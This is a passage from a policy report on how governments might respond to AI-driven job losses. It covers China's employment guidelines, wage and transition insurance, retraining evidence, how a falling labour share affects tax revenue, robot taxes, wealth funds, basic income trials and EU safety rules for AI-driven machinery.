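The employment-risk assessment is firmer. According to Rai, it applies to AI projects in areas subject to market-access requirements if they could significantly affect jobs. China keeps a list of activities that investors may enter only with official permission, so officials can ask about jobs when investors apply. The warehouse that bought robots would probably not need permission, so nobody would have to assess its plans. Neither Rai nor 聯合新聞網 mentions a power to refuse a project because it would destroy too many jobs.

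| Part of the plan | Who has to act | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing the job risks of some AI projects | Officials, and firms in areas that need permission | An instruction, with no reported penalty |
| Advance notice and a buffer period | Employers | Encouragement |
| Caution about AI in labour-intensive industries | Officials | A general direction, with no numbers or deadlines |
| Using AI first in dangerous or understaffed jobs | Officials | A general direction |
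| Paying unemployment insurance on time | Local authorities | An existing legal duty |

China's guidelines on AI and employment are an "opinion", a policy paper that sets tasks for ministries and local governments. A dismissed worker could not sue an employer under them. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) reports that local governments should carry them out according to local conditions, so practice will probably vary between provinces. State-owned companies may treat the guidelines' encouragement as closer to an order.

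Older laws bind employers more tightly. Under China's Labour Contract Law, a company that plans to lay off at least 20 people, or at least a tenth of its staff, must explain this to the union or the workforce 30 days ahead and report its plan to the labour authorities. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a map-data collector just because AI had taken over the task, since adopting AI was the company's own choice. The buffer period would add earlier warning and help with retraining, and could also cover layoffs too small to trigger the 30-day rule.

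Chen Bo, an economist at the National University of Singapore, supports the plan's emphasis on pace. In Lianhe Zaobao's *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警*, he argues that a new technology replaces workers quickly while the industries it creates take time to appear, and that governments can do more about the speed of replacement than about which industries emerge. Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit told the same newspaper that official guidance on layoffs might follow. Beijing has reason to worry, because 18% of people aged 16 to 24 in Chinese cities, not counting students, were unemployed in September. But it also wants rapid adoption, and more than 30% of larger manufacturers used AI by the end of 2025.

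### Steers

Governments can steer the choices of firms and workers without making those choices for them, and might do so by favouring pro-worker technology. *Building pro-worker AI*, a Brookings paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, calls a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable. A tool that lets a nurse diagnose conditions she would once have referred to a doctor fits the definition, but one that answers patients' calls so that the clinic needs fewer nurses does not.

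Governments can influence how employers use AI through government purchasing, research funding and conditions on subsidies. New York legislators have proposed taxing companies that replace workers, or withholding subsidies from them. Under China's plan, officials are to promote AI first where workers are scarce or the job is dangerous. In a 2025 academic article, the Chinese economist Cai Fang argued that raising productivity does not have to mean using less labour, and that laws and policy should discourage developers from making job replacement a goal.

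Officials would find it hard to decide which products deserve help, because the same software can replace workers or help them do more. A law firm could use will-drafting software to halve its team of clerks, or to offer cheap wills to people who never had one. A subsidy would have to depend on something officials can check, such as whether the firm kept its staff for two years, so it would also reward firms that would have kept them anyway. The payroll data described earlier give some support to favoring software that helps workers, since employment of young Americans fell only where people mostly hand tasks over to AI.

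Governments can steer workers towards occupations with shortages, such as nursing and the building trades. These jobs are safer than office work for now, though Brookings avoids calling them "future-proof". If GO-Science is right about physical automation, an electrician who qualifies in 2028 might face competition from machines before she is 40.

### Unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance is the largest buffer against the harm of losing a job. Workers or their employers pay contributions, and people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own receive a weekly payment for a limited time while they look for work. American states typically replace about half of previous pay for up to 26 weeks, but they cap the weekly payment, and the caps vary widely. Florida pays at most $275 a week, for as little as 12 weeks. Someone who earned $48,000 a year, or $923 a week, would receive about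 30% of their previous pay.

Britain's contribution-based unemployment benefit pays everyone the same rate, under £100 a week for six months, or about an eighth of typical full-time pay. Denmark pays up to 90% of previous earnings, subject to a cap, for up to two years. It combines this with easy hiring and firing and heavy spending on job search and training, a model known as flexicurity. Danish law thus protects workers' incomes rather than their jobs, so a firm that brings in AI can cut staff quickly. In China, part of the difficulty is access to support. Cai, in *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?*, recommends reforming both the welfare system and household registration, which ties many public services to a person's official home and disadvantages migrants who work elsewhere.

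American employers who lay off more people usually pay a higher rate of unemployment tax, which slightly discourages layoffs. But an insurer that stopped replacing clerks who left would pay nothing extra.

The EU's fund for displaced workers, created in 2006 for people who lost jobs to globalisation, now also covers those who lose them to automation. It helps governments pay for retraining and job search, generally after at least 200 redundancies, while each country remains responsible for unemployment benefit. Job losses spread slowly across many small offices would seldom qualify.

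### One clerk and wage insurance

Unemployment insurance stops when a person finds work, even if the new job pays much less. Wage insurance starts at that point and replaces part of the lost pay. The United States ran such a scheme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Someone aged 50 or over who took a new job paying less than $50,000 a year could receive half the difference between the old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years.

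For example, a 52-year-old claims clerk who earned $48,000 and qualifies under these rules might take a $34,000 job at a dental surgery. The insurance pays half of the $14,000 gap, or $7,000 a year, until it reaches the $10,000 limit after about 17 months. She receives $41,000 in the first year, $37,000 in the second and $34,000 after that.

She could hold out for something better instead. Suppose that unemployment insurance pays her $450 a week for 26 weeks, and that she would then find a job at $40,000. Her income over the two years after the layoff would be:

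| Her choice | Without wage insurance | With wage insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Take the $34,000 job now | $68,000 | $78,000 |
| Wait six months for the $40,000 job | $71,700 | $77,700 |

Without wage insurance, she would be $3,700 better off waiting. With it, she would be very slightly better off starting now, even though the insurance would also top up the $40,000 job. Critics object that this pays people to settle for worse jobs, and from the third year on she would earn $6,000 a year less than if she had waited. But the better job might take a year to appear, or never appear, and then she would have done better to start at the surgery. She might also get a raise there.

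On the same figures, wage insurance could pay for itself. If she starts now because of it, the government pays her $10,000 over two years instead of $11,700 in unemployment benefit, and collects tax on more months of wages. If she would have taken the job at once anyway, the $10,000 is an extra cost.

### What happened to workers who lost jobs to trade

The US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) in 1962 to help workers who lost their jobs because of trade. When a factory closed, its workers could petition the Labor Department to certify that trade was the cause. If the department agreed, they could get retraining, and income support while they trained. The program stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022.

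Two studies of TAA reached opposite conclusions. One was a 2012 evaluation that the research firm Mathematica led for the Labor Department. Peter Schochet and his colleagues matched participants with similar people who had claimed only ordinary unemployment insurance, and followed both groups for four years. The participants earned much less during the first two years, when many were training, and still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth. An accompanying analysis put the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

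Benjamin Hyman (2018) compared laid-off workers who were approved for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) with those who were rejected. The Labor Department assigned petitions to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved far more than others. Whether a group of workers got help therefore depended partly on luck, which makes the approved and the rejected easier to compare. Hyman followed about 300,000 workers in Census records. Those who got TAA gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained, but ten years after the layoff they had earned about $50,000 more in total. By then, they no longer earned more per year than the workers who were rejected.

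Hyman's method is more convincing, because people whose factory closed under pressure from imports probably had worse prospects than other unemployed people, in ways that matching on age and past pay would miss. The Mathematica participants also finished training around the time of the 2008 financial crisis. So retraining probably did help, at least for workers whose cases could have gone either way. But Hyman's method works only because investigators disagreed about similar cases. If a programme required proof that AI had caused a layoff, its decisions would be just as arbitrary, and investigators would have less evidence, since customs at least keeps records of imports.

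The evidence on wage insurance is cleaner. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared TAA workers just over the minimum age of 50 with those just under it, who were otherwise much alike. The older group were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be in work during the two years after the layoff, and earned over $18,000 more in total over four years, mainly because they went back to work sooner. The researchers calculate that the scheme paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit payments. An earlier randomised experiment in Canada offered displaced workers three-quarters of their lost earnings if they found full-time work within about six months, but it had only a small, brief effect on employment. Workers of about 50 from declining industries may be more at risk of long unemployment, which could explain part of the difference.

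Training programmes vary greatly in quality. Brookings judges that the United States spends little on training by the standards of rich countries and gets a poor return. A former labour secretary called the system "train and pray". Programmes that train people for specific jobs with employers who are hiring get better results. In randomised trials reviewed by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, such programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%. The participants were low-paid workers screened for motivation and basic skills, so redundant office staff who had not been screened would probably gain less.

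Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* argues from the failures of trade assistance that help should match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers choose. A scheme that takes a year to decide whether a layoff qualifies is too slow, however generous it is.

### Transition insurance and its cost

*A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) proposes a new form of insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts and estimates its cost. The economist Robert Litan has worked on insurance of this kind for a quarter of a century. Whether such a plan is affordable depends on who qualifies, how much they get and how many of them there are.

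In 2001 Litan and Lori Kletzer proposed covering anyone who had held a full-time job for at least two years and lost it because a plant closed or a position disappeared, whatever the cause. Once they found new work, they would receive half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year, until two years after the layoff, so people who found work sooner would collect for longer. The expected cost was roughly $3 billion to $4 billion a year, or about twice that at today's prices. Covering every cause removes the need to investigate why each job was lost, but the programme would then also pay for millions of ordinary layoffs.

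The cost of the insurance depends heavily on the labour market. If a million people a year qualified and each received $6,000 a year for two years, two million people would be receiving payments at any time. That would cost $12 billion a year, or about $75 per employed American. If AI tripled the number of claimants and raised the average payment to $9,000, the cost would reach $54 billion, or nearly $340 per worker. These figures are invented, but an estimate based on a normal year could be several times too low in the years when the insurance mattered most. The government would need to build up a reserve in advance or clearly promise to cover the difference from general taxation.

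### When many occupations shrink at once

Economists have estimated that competition from China eliminated up to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, or up to about 200,000 a year. If AI eliminated a tenth of American jobs in five years, the losses would be 3.2 million a year, 16 times as many. This is an illustration, not a forecast. Areas that lost their factories to Chinese competition still had lower employment more than a decade later.

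Wage insurance works only if there are lower-paid jobs to take. In the 2000s a former machinist could become a delivery driver because few delivery drivers were losing their jobs. If clerks, junior accountants and call-centre staff all looked for reception work at the same time, wage insurance would mostly help some of them get those jobs ahead of the others. It might also lower pay, since employers would know that the subsidy would top up applicants' wages.

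Bruno Crépon and colleagues measured this effect in a French experiment that randomly varied the share of unemployed young graduates who received intensive job-placement help across 235 local areas. Those who got the help found stable jobs faster, but partly at the expense of those who did not, particularly where jobs were scarce. Comparing helped and unhelped people within one town would therefore have overstated the benefit. Hyman's studies of TAA could overstate it in the same way, though probably only modestly, because the workers they covered were a small part of the labour market.

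Retraining also depends on the target occupation still hiring when the course ends. Two-year courses worked reasonably well when students could assume this, but a redundant clerk who starts a bookkeeping course in 2027 can't. Shorter courses reduce the risk, and the widely recognised certificates suggested earlier for apprentices would too.

Like notice and unemployment benefit, wage insurance does little for graduates who never get hired. The American scheme would also exclude many of the office workers now at risk. A programmer whose salary fell from $110,000 to $70,000 would get nothing, because the new salary is above the scheme's $50,000 limit.

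### Shifts

The measures Brookings calls "shifts" would change the role of paid work. They include public wealth funds, a guaranteed income, a shorter working week and state-guaranteed jobs. The costs of the first two depend on the tax questions discussed in the next section.

A shorter working week could spread the remaining work among more people. An office that needs 4,000 hours of work a week can employ 100 people for 40 hours each or 125 for 32, but either the employer pays for the extra 25 or staff accept a lower weekly wage. In a British trial in 2022, 61 companies cut hours without cutting pay, and 56 of them chose to continue. The companies had volunteered, and many had little reason to hire because they kept up output by holding fewer meetings. Marcello Estevão and Filipa Sá found no clear gain in total employment after France cut its standard week to 35 hours around 2000.

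A small test of a job guarantee has had encouraging results. In 2020 the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering paid work to everyone unemployed for more than a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that participants had higher incomes, felt more secure and had more contact with other people. Only about a hundred people took part, and finding useful jobs for a million would be much harder.

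### Would targeted help be enough?

Some researchers think most people in jobs exposed to AI could cope without large new programmes. Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) describes a Brookings study that looked at workers' savings, skills, age and local job markets as well as their exposure. It found that workers in many of the most exposed occupations also have good pay, varied skills and wide professional networks. About 6 million Americans, many of them clerical and administrative staff, combine high exposure with little ability to adjust. On this view, governments should fund longer and more generous unemployment insurance, and concentrate other help on that group.

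This seems right if displacement is slow, but the study measured how well people could adapt in a normal labour market. Savings help a software engineer whether she loses her job alone or along with many others, but her network is less valuable when the people in it are looking for work too.

Opponents of slowing automation add that doing so gives up its benefits. Democracy Journal's *The AI Jobs Paradox* argues that lower prices create work, and gives the car industry as an example. American carmakers adopted the assembly line in 1913 and employed hundreds of thousands of people by 1929. Demand for most products, including wills, would not grow as much as it did for cars. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also calls for the United States to win the AI race so that authoritarian countries don't set the rules, and its first measure is better training.

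The cost of a brake on automation depends on what the worker would otherwise do. Suppose a law keeps a clerk in her job for a year when software could do the same work for $5,000. If she would have moved to a job producing $40,000 of value, the economy loses $35,000. If she would have been unemployed, it saves $5,000. Brakes therefore cost less when other jobs are scarce. A government could prepare them now but leave them off in ordinary years, for example with a law that lengthens notice periods when unemployment rises. Even then, a brake left on too long would hold back the lower prices and new firms that lead to new jobs.

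### Two American proposals from late 2026

In November the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group that concentrates on inequality, published *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026). It argues that uncertainty about the speed and size of job losses is no excuse for failing to pass measures that would help workers today. A task force from the Special Competitive Studies Project and Nvidia made recommendations in December, including the data partnership described earlier. Its first report, *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), also warned that the country does "not have the luxury of waiting for certainty".

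The two groups agree on urgency, but Equitable Growth starts with people who lose their jobs, while SCSP starts with an economy in transition. SCSP gives most weight to AI adoption, investment in the workforce and education reform, with government working alongside industry and universities. Both approaches have a place, since people who lose their jobs need income as well as new skills.

Nvidia's commercial interest affects its training proposals as well as the data partnership, because training people to use AI increases demand for its chips, while a brake on automation would reduce it. The proposals may still be right, but legislators should notice that a plan from Nvidia is likely to leave out measures that would slow automation. Brookings reports that Anthropic supports wage insurance, which also suits Anthropic's commercial interest because it compensates displaced workers without slowing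 down the company's customers. There is good evidence for wage insurance, but retraining has a more mixed record. Legislators who hear from industry that skills are the answer should ask which jobs the courses lead to and whether the employers offering those jobs have agreed to hire.

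## What would happen to tax revenue, and how could the gains be shared?

Unemployment benefit, wage insurance and job guarantees all cost money, and governments raise much of their money from the wages that AI might replace. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecasts Britain's public finances independently of ministers. Its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October Budget, projects that income tax and National Insurance (the contributions that workers and employers pay on earnings) will bring in about £580 billion this financial year, almost half of all tax revenue. Corporation tax, which companies pay on profits, will bring in £109 billion. Most income tax comes from wages, though some comes from pensions, rents and dividends.

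Taxes on labour provide about half of tax revenue across the EU, and the US federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes. China is less exposed to falling wages because it gets less than a tenth of its tax revenue from personal income tax and more than a third from value-added tax (VAT), a tax on consumer spending. Falling wages would hurt its budget mainly by reducing social insurance contributions and consumer spending.

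### How a smaller wage share cuts revenue

Suppose workers in a country earn 60 and owners of capital earn 40, for a total income of 100. If the government taxes wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, it collects 18 from workers and 6 from owners, or 24 in total. If AI shifts income until workers earn 40 and owners earn 60, the government collects only 21, although total income is still 100. Total income would then have to grow by about 14% for the same tax rates to raise 24 again.

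Displaced workers also need support, and companies may book some of their profits in other countries. The table adds 3 for extra benefits, then assumes that a quarter of profits escape tax.

| Invented example | Revenue from an income of 100 | Revenue needed | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers earn 60 | 24 | 24 | None |
| Workers earn 40 | 21 | 24 | 14% |
| Benefits also cost 3 more | 21 | 27 | 29% |
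| A quarter of profits also go abroad | 18.75 | 27 | 44% |

A scenario in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) uses actual British tax rates, which average 46% on wages and 27% on profits. In the scenario, wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 20% in 2075-76, and profits rise to match. Tax revenue falls from about 38% of GDP to just under 35%. In today's economy, the loss would be around £120 billion a year, more than corporation tax now raises.

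The OBR presents this as an illustration, at the upper end of what economists have suggested, and considers AI's net effect on the labour share unclear. It estimates that over the next ten years AI could replace the work of about 10% of the British workforce and complement the work of another 30%. Labour's share of British income, measured more broadly than wages alone, has stayed at around 55% since the mid-1980s, while computers and the internet spread. AI would have to differ from those technologies to lower the share permanently.

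The scenario also leaves out any extra growth. The OBR's central estimate is that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. If that lasted for 45 years, GDP would be about 9% larger, which would recover most or all of the lost revenue in pounds. But that money would also be needed for other spending. Even with no disruption from AI, the OBR projects that public spending will rise from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 49% by 2075-76, largely because of an ageing population and rising health costs.

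Some commentators think that AI companies' demand for finance has helped to push up the interest rates that governments pay on their debt. The Office for Budget Responsibility estimates that a rise of one percentage point in those rates would cost Britain about £16 billion a year. But AI could also make public services cheaper to run.

### What the watchdog expects by 2031

The OBR's October forecast shows little sign of an AI shock. It has unemployment peaking at 5.1% in the second quarter of 2027 and then falling to 4.1%, according to FE News' *Budget 2026* (2026). By contrast, in GO-Science's Transformation Economy scenario, unemployment reaches recession levels by 2030 and much of the profit goes abroad.

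These don't contradict each other, because the OBR has to give a central estimate under current policy, whereas GO-Science describes a possible future without saying how likely it is. But the OBR's forecast is weaker evidence against mass displacement than it looks, because it assumes that unemployment will return to an estimated normal rate of 4.1%. It could show lasting job losses only if the OBR raised that rate. The OBR says it is still monitoring how to reflect AI in its employment forecasts. It also notes that tax records suggest the job market is soft more because of weak hiring than because people are leaving work. Researchers have linked the same pattern among young Americans to AI, though in Britain high energy prices and interest rates could explain it.

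The government is on course to meet its main borrowing rule by £15 billion, which leaves little room for a bad surprise. In March the OBR estimated that if unemployment peaked at around 7%, borrowing would be £20 billion a year higher on average. Unemployment peaked at about 8.5% after the 2008 financial crisis, and a return to that level would cost more.

### Higher taxes on capital

The simplest response would be to raise more tax from profits, dividends and capital gains. In the invented country, raising the tax rate on capital from 15% to 20% would replace the revenue lost when workers' income fell to 40. Also covering the extra benefits would take a rate of 25%, or 33% if a quarter of profits went abroad. However, higher rates would give companies more reason to move profits abroad.

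How much tax revenue the state loses when AI replaces a worker depends on the worker's pay. Suppose a firm replaces an accountant earning £60,000 with software that costs £8,000 a year. At 2025-26 rates, the state collected about £22,900 a year in income tax and National Insurance from her job. If the firm keeps the whole saving as profit, corporation tax at 25% brings in about £15,100, so the state loses £7,800 a year. If the same software replaces a worker on £30,000, whose job brought in about £8,600 a year, the state loses about £2,200. Each well-paid office job lost therefore reduces revenue by more, and this is also the work that present AI systems do best.

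The tax loss would be larger if competition forced the firm to pass the saving on to customers, although the government would recover some of it when they spent the money elsewhere. The loss would disappear if the accountant found another job at the same pay. Tax revenue therefore depends at least as much on re-employment as on tax rates.

Taxing capital can also reduce investment. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages hold up under automation only if the economy builds enough machines and power stations, so a tax that slowed investment could hurt the workers it was meant to help. Letting firms deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately largely avoids the slowdown. If a firm buys a machine for £100 and gets back £108 a year later, it earns 8%. With a 25% tax and an immediate deduction, the machine effectively costs £75 and returns £81, which is still 8%. The government in effect pays a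 quarter of the cost and receives a quarter of the proceeds, so it gains most when profits are exceptionally high. Britain has allowed this deduction for most machinery since 2023, and the US made a similar one permanent in 2025.

Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labour at more than 25% but equipment and software at only about 5%. This gap can lead firms to automate even when a machine is no more efficient than the worker. Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson have since argued for bringing the two rates closer together. Governments could do this by cutting payroll taxes, but that would reduce their revenue further.

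Raising taxes on the remaining wages would be worse. HRreview's *Treasury watchdog warns higher taxes risk hitting labour supply* describes an OBR scenario in which tax thresholds rise only with prices. Around two-thirds of earners could then pay income tax at 40% or more by 2075-76. The OBR said this would have "a large negative labour supply effect".

Britain also can't easily tax the profits of American AI companies. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, notes that AI models are expensive to develop but cheap to copy, so a company can serve British customers with few staff or buildings in Britain. More than 140 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, but in January 2026 they accepted a deal that exempts American multinationals from its main rules. Britain's digital services tax takes 2% of the British revenue of large search engines, social media platforms and online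 marketplaces, and the OBR expects it to raise £1.1 billion this year.

Consumption taxes avoid this problem because they apply wherever the seller books its profits. In 2025 Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argued that governments should rely on them more as the labour share falls, and turn to taxing AI systems if those systems come to absorb most of what the economy produces. Each percentage point of VAT raises about £9 billion in Britain, so replacing £120 billion would mean raising the rate from 20% to about 33%, even if people spent as much as before. VAT also takes a much larger share of income from poorer households, which spend most of what they earn, than from rich owners, who save most of theirs.

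### Taxes on robots and AI use

A robot tax charges firms for each machine or for each worker a machine replaces. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one on large companies in October 2025. The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a robot. Dishwashers also replace labour, and a company could avoid a tax on humanoid robots by buying conveyor belts instead. South Korea took an easier approach in 2017 by reducing a tax break for firms that invested in automation.

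Economists who have studied robot taxes mostly favour small or temporary ones. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best rate would be between 1% and 3.7%. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that taxing robots makes sense only until today's routine workers retire, because those workers can't easily retrain. Their models don't include machines that can do nearly every job. The results suggest that a robot tax can slow a painful transition but isn't a lasting source of revenue.

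AI companies could instead pay a levy on their sales, or on the number of tokens their models produce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested in May 2025 that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model could go to the government for redistribution, and acknowledged that this was against his economic interest. In the accountant's case, a 3% levy would raise £240 a year, against a loss of £7,800. The rate would have to be almost 100% to make up the loss. Most of the gain goes to the firm that saves her salary and to its customers, so most of the money would have to come from them rather than from the company that sells the software.

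A small levy could still fund specific programs. In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into an AI Horizon Fund to support training and energy infrastructure. A levy could also suit the companies, since a rate of 3% is much easier to accept than limits on which jobs they may automate.

A tax on AI use would raise the cost of a tool that helps nurses make diagnoses as much as the cost of a system that replaces nurses. Firms could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers, and large firms could move the work to another country. For reasons like these, International Monetary Fund staff advised against special taxes on AI in 2024 and preferred stronger taxes on capital income in general.

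### Public wealth funds

A government can also share the gains from AI by owning part of the companies that earn those gains. Norway's fund, built on oil revenue, is worth about $2 trillion and owns roughly 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Alaska's fund, also built on oil, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and the 2025 dividend was $1,000.

A public fund that owns company shares works partly as insurance. If AI replaces many workers and makes companies richer, the fund grows when people need the money. If AI achieves less than expected, the fund does badly, but more people keep their jobs. Britain has few leading AI companies to tax, but it could still buy shares in foreign ones.

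The difficulty is how large the fund would need to be. If it earned 4% a year after inflation and paid out all of it, giving each of Britain's 56.8 million adults £1,000 a year would take a fund of about £1.4 trillion, or 45% of GDP. A £100 billion fund would pay each adult about £70 a year.

Britain no longer has a large oil surplus to invest. It could borrow, but the government now pays about 5% on ten-year loans, so the fund would make the country poorer unless it earned more than that. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that large companies pay a yearly tax in shares worth 2.5% of their market value. A fund that kept those shares would own about a fifth of each company after ten years. Companies would not need cash to pay the tax, but existing shareholders would bear the cost, and companies might move their headquarters to avoid it.

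In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American a stake in growth from AI. Anthropic had included public wealth funds in an October 2025 list of economists' ideas for the most disruptive scenarios. The companies have an interest in such funds, because the treasury and voters who received dividends from AI companies would lose money if a regulator stopped a product. The US government already faces a version of this conflict, since it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025. A fund that invested across the whole stock market would give the government and voters less reason to protect any one company, and would gain from AI wherever the profits appeared.

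### Basic income and the $1,000 trial

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no test of need and no requirement to look for work. It would reach the graduates whom unemployment insurance misses, and nobody would have to prove that AI took their job. In January 2026 Jason Stockwood, the UK's investment minister, told the Financial Times that some form of it might be needed to help people in industries that AI disrupts.

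Paying every British adult £500 a month would cost about £340 billion a year, nearly as much as income tax now raises and close to the whole welfare budget of £353 billion. But abolishing every existing benefit to pay for it would leave many pensioners and disabled people much worse off, since the full state pension is more than £1,000 a month. The net cost would be lower if higher taxes took the payment back from people with good incomes, but they would then face higher tax rates on their earnings, which is the problem the OBR warned about.

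One of the largest American trials tested how people respond to regular cash payments. OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped fund, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois with household incomes below three times the federal poverty line. It randomly chose 1,000 to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, which helped keep them in the study. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the first results in 2024.

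People who received $1,000 a month worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were about two percentage points less likely to be in the labour force. Their yearly income apart from the payments was about $1,500 lower, but they received $11,400 a year more in payments. They spent more on food, rent and transport and gave more help to other people. They did not find noticeably better jobs. Stress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these improvements later faded, and the researchers found no clear gain in physical health.

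Supporters and critics of the payments can both cite these results. Most people kept working, but the payments reduced earnings and didn't transform people's lives. If AI left too few jobs for everyone who wanted one, a small fall in working hours would matter less and might even free some work for others.

The trial could not show what a national scheme would do. Donors paid for it, so no participant faced the taxes that a permanent scheme would need. A thousand people spread over two states were too few to push up rents or wages, but payments to every adult might raise both. Participants also knew the money would stop after three years, so they had good reason not to give up their careers. And they could still look for ordinary jobs, which would be scarcer for workers displaced in a slump.

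Alaska's dividend gives some evidence on these points because it is permanent and goes to nearly everyone in the state. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that it did not reduce overall employment, perhaps because people spent the money locally, though more people worked part-time. But the dividend is far too small to live on.

### Wider ownership of capital

Governments could help people own shares themselves instead of owning shares on their behalf. At present, the richest tenth of American households hold nearly nine-tenths of household-owned shares, so most people would gain little from a rise in profits. A later government would also find individual accounts harder to take over than a national fund, although the accounts would still depend on the law.

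Under a 2025 law, the US government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, the $1,000 would grow to about $3,400 in 18 years, before inflation. That is too little to replace a wage and would come too late to help an accountant who loses her job in 2029. The accounts are supposed to narrow the gap between richer and poorer families, but they may widen it, because families can add their own money and the better-off will add the most.

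Employees could also receive shares in the firms they work for. Sanders proposed in 2019 that large companies hand 20% of their stock to their workers over time. The benefit would depend on where people work. Staff at an AI company could become rich, while staff at an insurer that AI put out of business would lose both their jobs and the savings they held in its shares.

### Should governments wait for measured displacement?

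The case for waiting is stronger for taxes than for most other preparation. Labour's share of national income in Britain has barely changed in 40 years, and Acemoglu expects AI to have only a small effect over the next ten. A special tax introduced now would discourage adoption of AI before anyone knew whether the tax was needed, and slower adoption would also cost the Treasury money. The OBR estimated in 2025 that if productivity grew half a percentage point a year faster than forecast, annual borrowing would be about £50 billion lower by 2030-31.

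A government can also change tax rates fairly quickly once it has decided to. Britain announced a rise in corporation tax in March 2021, and it took effect in April 2023. That delay of about two years is short compared with the decades over which the OBR's scenario unfolds, but not compared with the sudden job losses of the Transformation Economy.

A finance minister who waits for proof that the labour share has begun to fall may have to wait several years, because statisticians revise official figures. In September 2026, for example, the Office for National Statistics raised its estimate of annual growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0%.

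Governments could prepare now without raising tax rates. They could decide how to define the sales of AI companies that have no office in the country, and require those companies to report them. They could also build a system that can pay every adult. Britain had no such system when energy prices soared in 2022, so it had to pass help through electricity suppliers.

A wealth fund is the one measure that clearly takes years to build up, but a government that started now could pay too much for shares, because prices already reflect investors' hopes for AI. A fund that bought at the top of a boom would lose public money if those hopes proved too high. Buying in equal yearly amounts would reduce that risk, and a later government could stop buying if the case for the fund weakened.

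## What rules do robots and self-driving vehicles need?

Robots and self-driving vehicles can injure people. Governments manage that danger with safety rules, which set conditions for selling and using a machine, and with liability law, which determines who pays when it hurts somebody. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for machines that stay in one place, do one job and never change after they leave the factory.

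Safety rules that rely on listing a machine's dangers in advance and inspecting it once suit a welding robot in a car plant, which works behind a fence and repeats the same movements for years. They are a poor fit for a robot that helps care-home residents out of bed, because it works within reach of frail people and its AI model chooses movements that no engineer wrote out. The manufacturer can also change the robot's behaviour overnight with a software update, so an inspection done a few months earlier may reveal little about how it behaves now.

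An emergency stop that cuts power can be dangerous. A welding arm that loses power stays where it is, but a two-legged robot falls over, possibly onto the person who pressed the button.

### Which risks existing rules cover

Perlo and colleagues found that American, British and EU policy barely covers five of the 12 risks in their survey. These are the economic risks mentioned earlier and two social ones: unhealthy attachment to machines, and social change that outpaces people's ability to adapt. The gaps exist partly because safety law works best with things an inspector can measure. A laboratory can measure how hard a robot arm hits a dummy, but it has no test for whether a lonely resident will come to depend on the robot.

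Existing law covers privacy better, at least on paper. Data protection law in the EU and the UK limits what companies may record, but people can't easily object to a delivery robot recording them when they don't know who owns it. The law also gives people a right to human review when a machine alone makes a significant decision about them. A robot guard that turns someone away from a hospital might be making such a decision, and it is unclear how that person could reach a human reviewer in time.

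Most changes to the rules since the survey concern physical safety, so the economic and social gaps have probably not narrowed much.

### The EU's rules for machines

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027, as Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* explains. Most manufacturers can check their own machines against it, but an outside body must assess a machine if self-learning software performs a safety function, such as detecting a person in the machine's path. If a towel-folding robot uses AI to plan its movements but an ordinary sensor to stop when somebody comes close, its maker may be able to certify it without an outside body examining the AI.

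The EU's AI Act treats AI that performs a safety function in many regulated products as high-risk, so robot makers were facing two sets of requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, removed most of the overlap. The AI Act's detailed requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write matching ones into the Machinery Regulation, including rules on human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028.

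*AI omnibus* (2026), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, estimates that the change saves a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI now does work that mechanical guards and human judgement used to do, so its failure could kill someone. The effect on safety depends on what the Commission writes. The clearest drawback is delay, because the AI Act's original timetable would have brought in its last requirements by August 2027.

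Manufacturers can show compliance by following technical standards written for the AI Act, but those are late too. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to assess risks against current standards until the official ones appear, and to keep up with the state of science to avoid liability.

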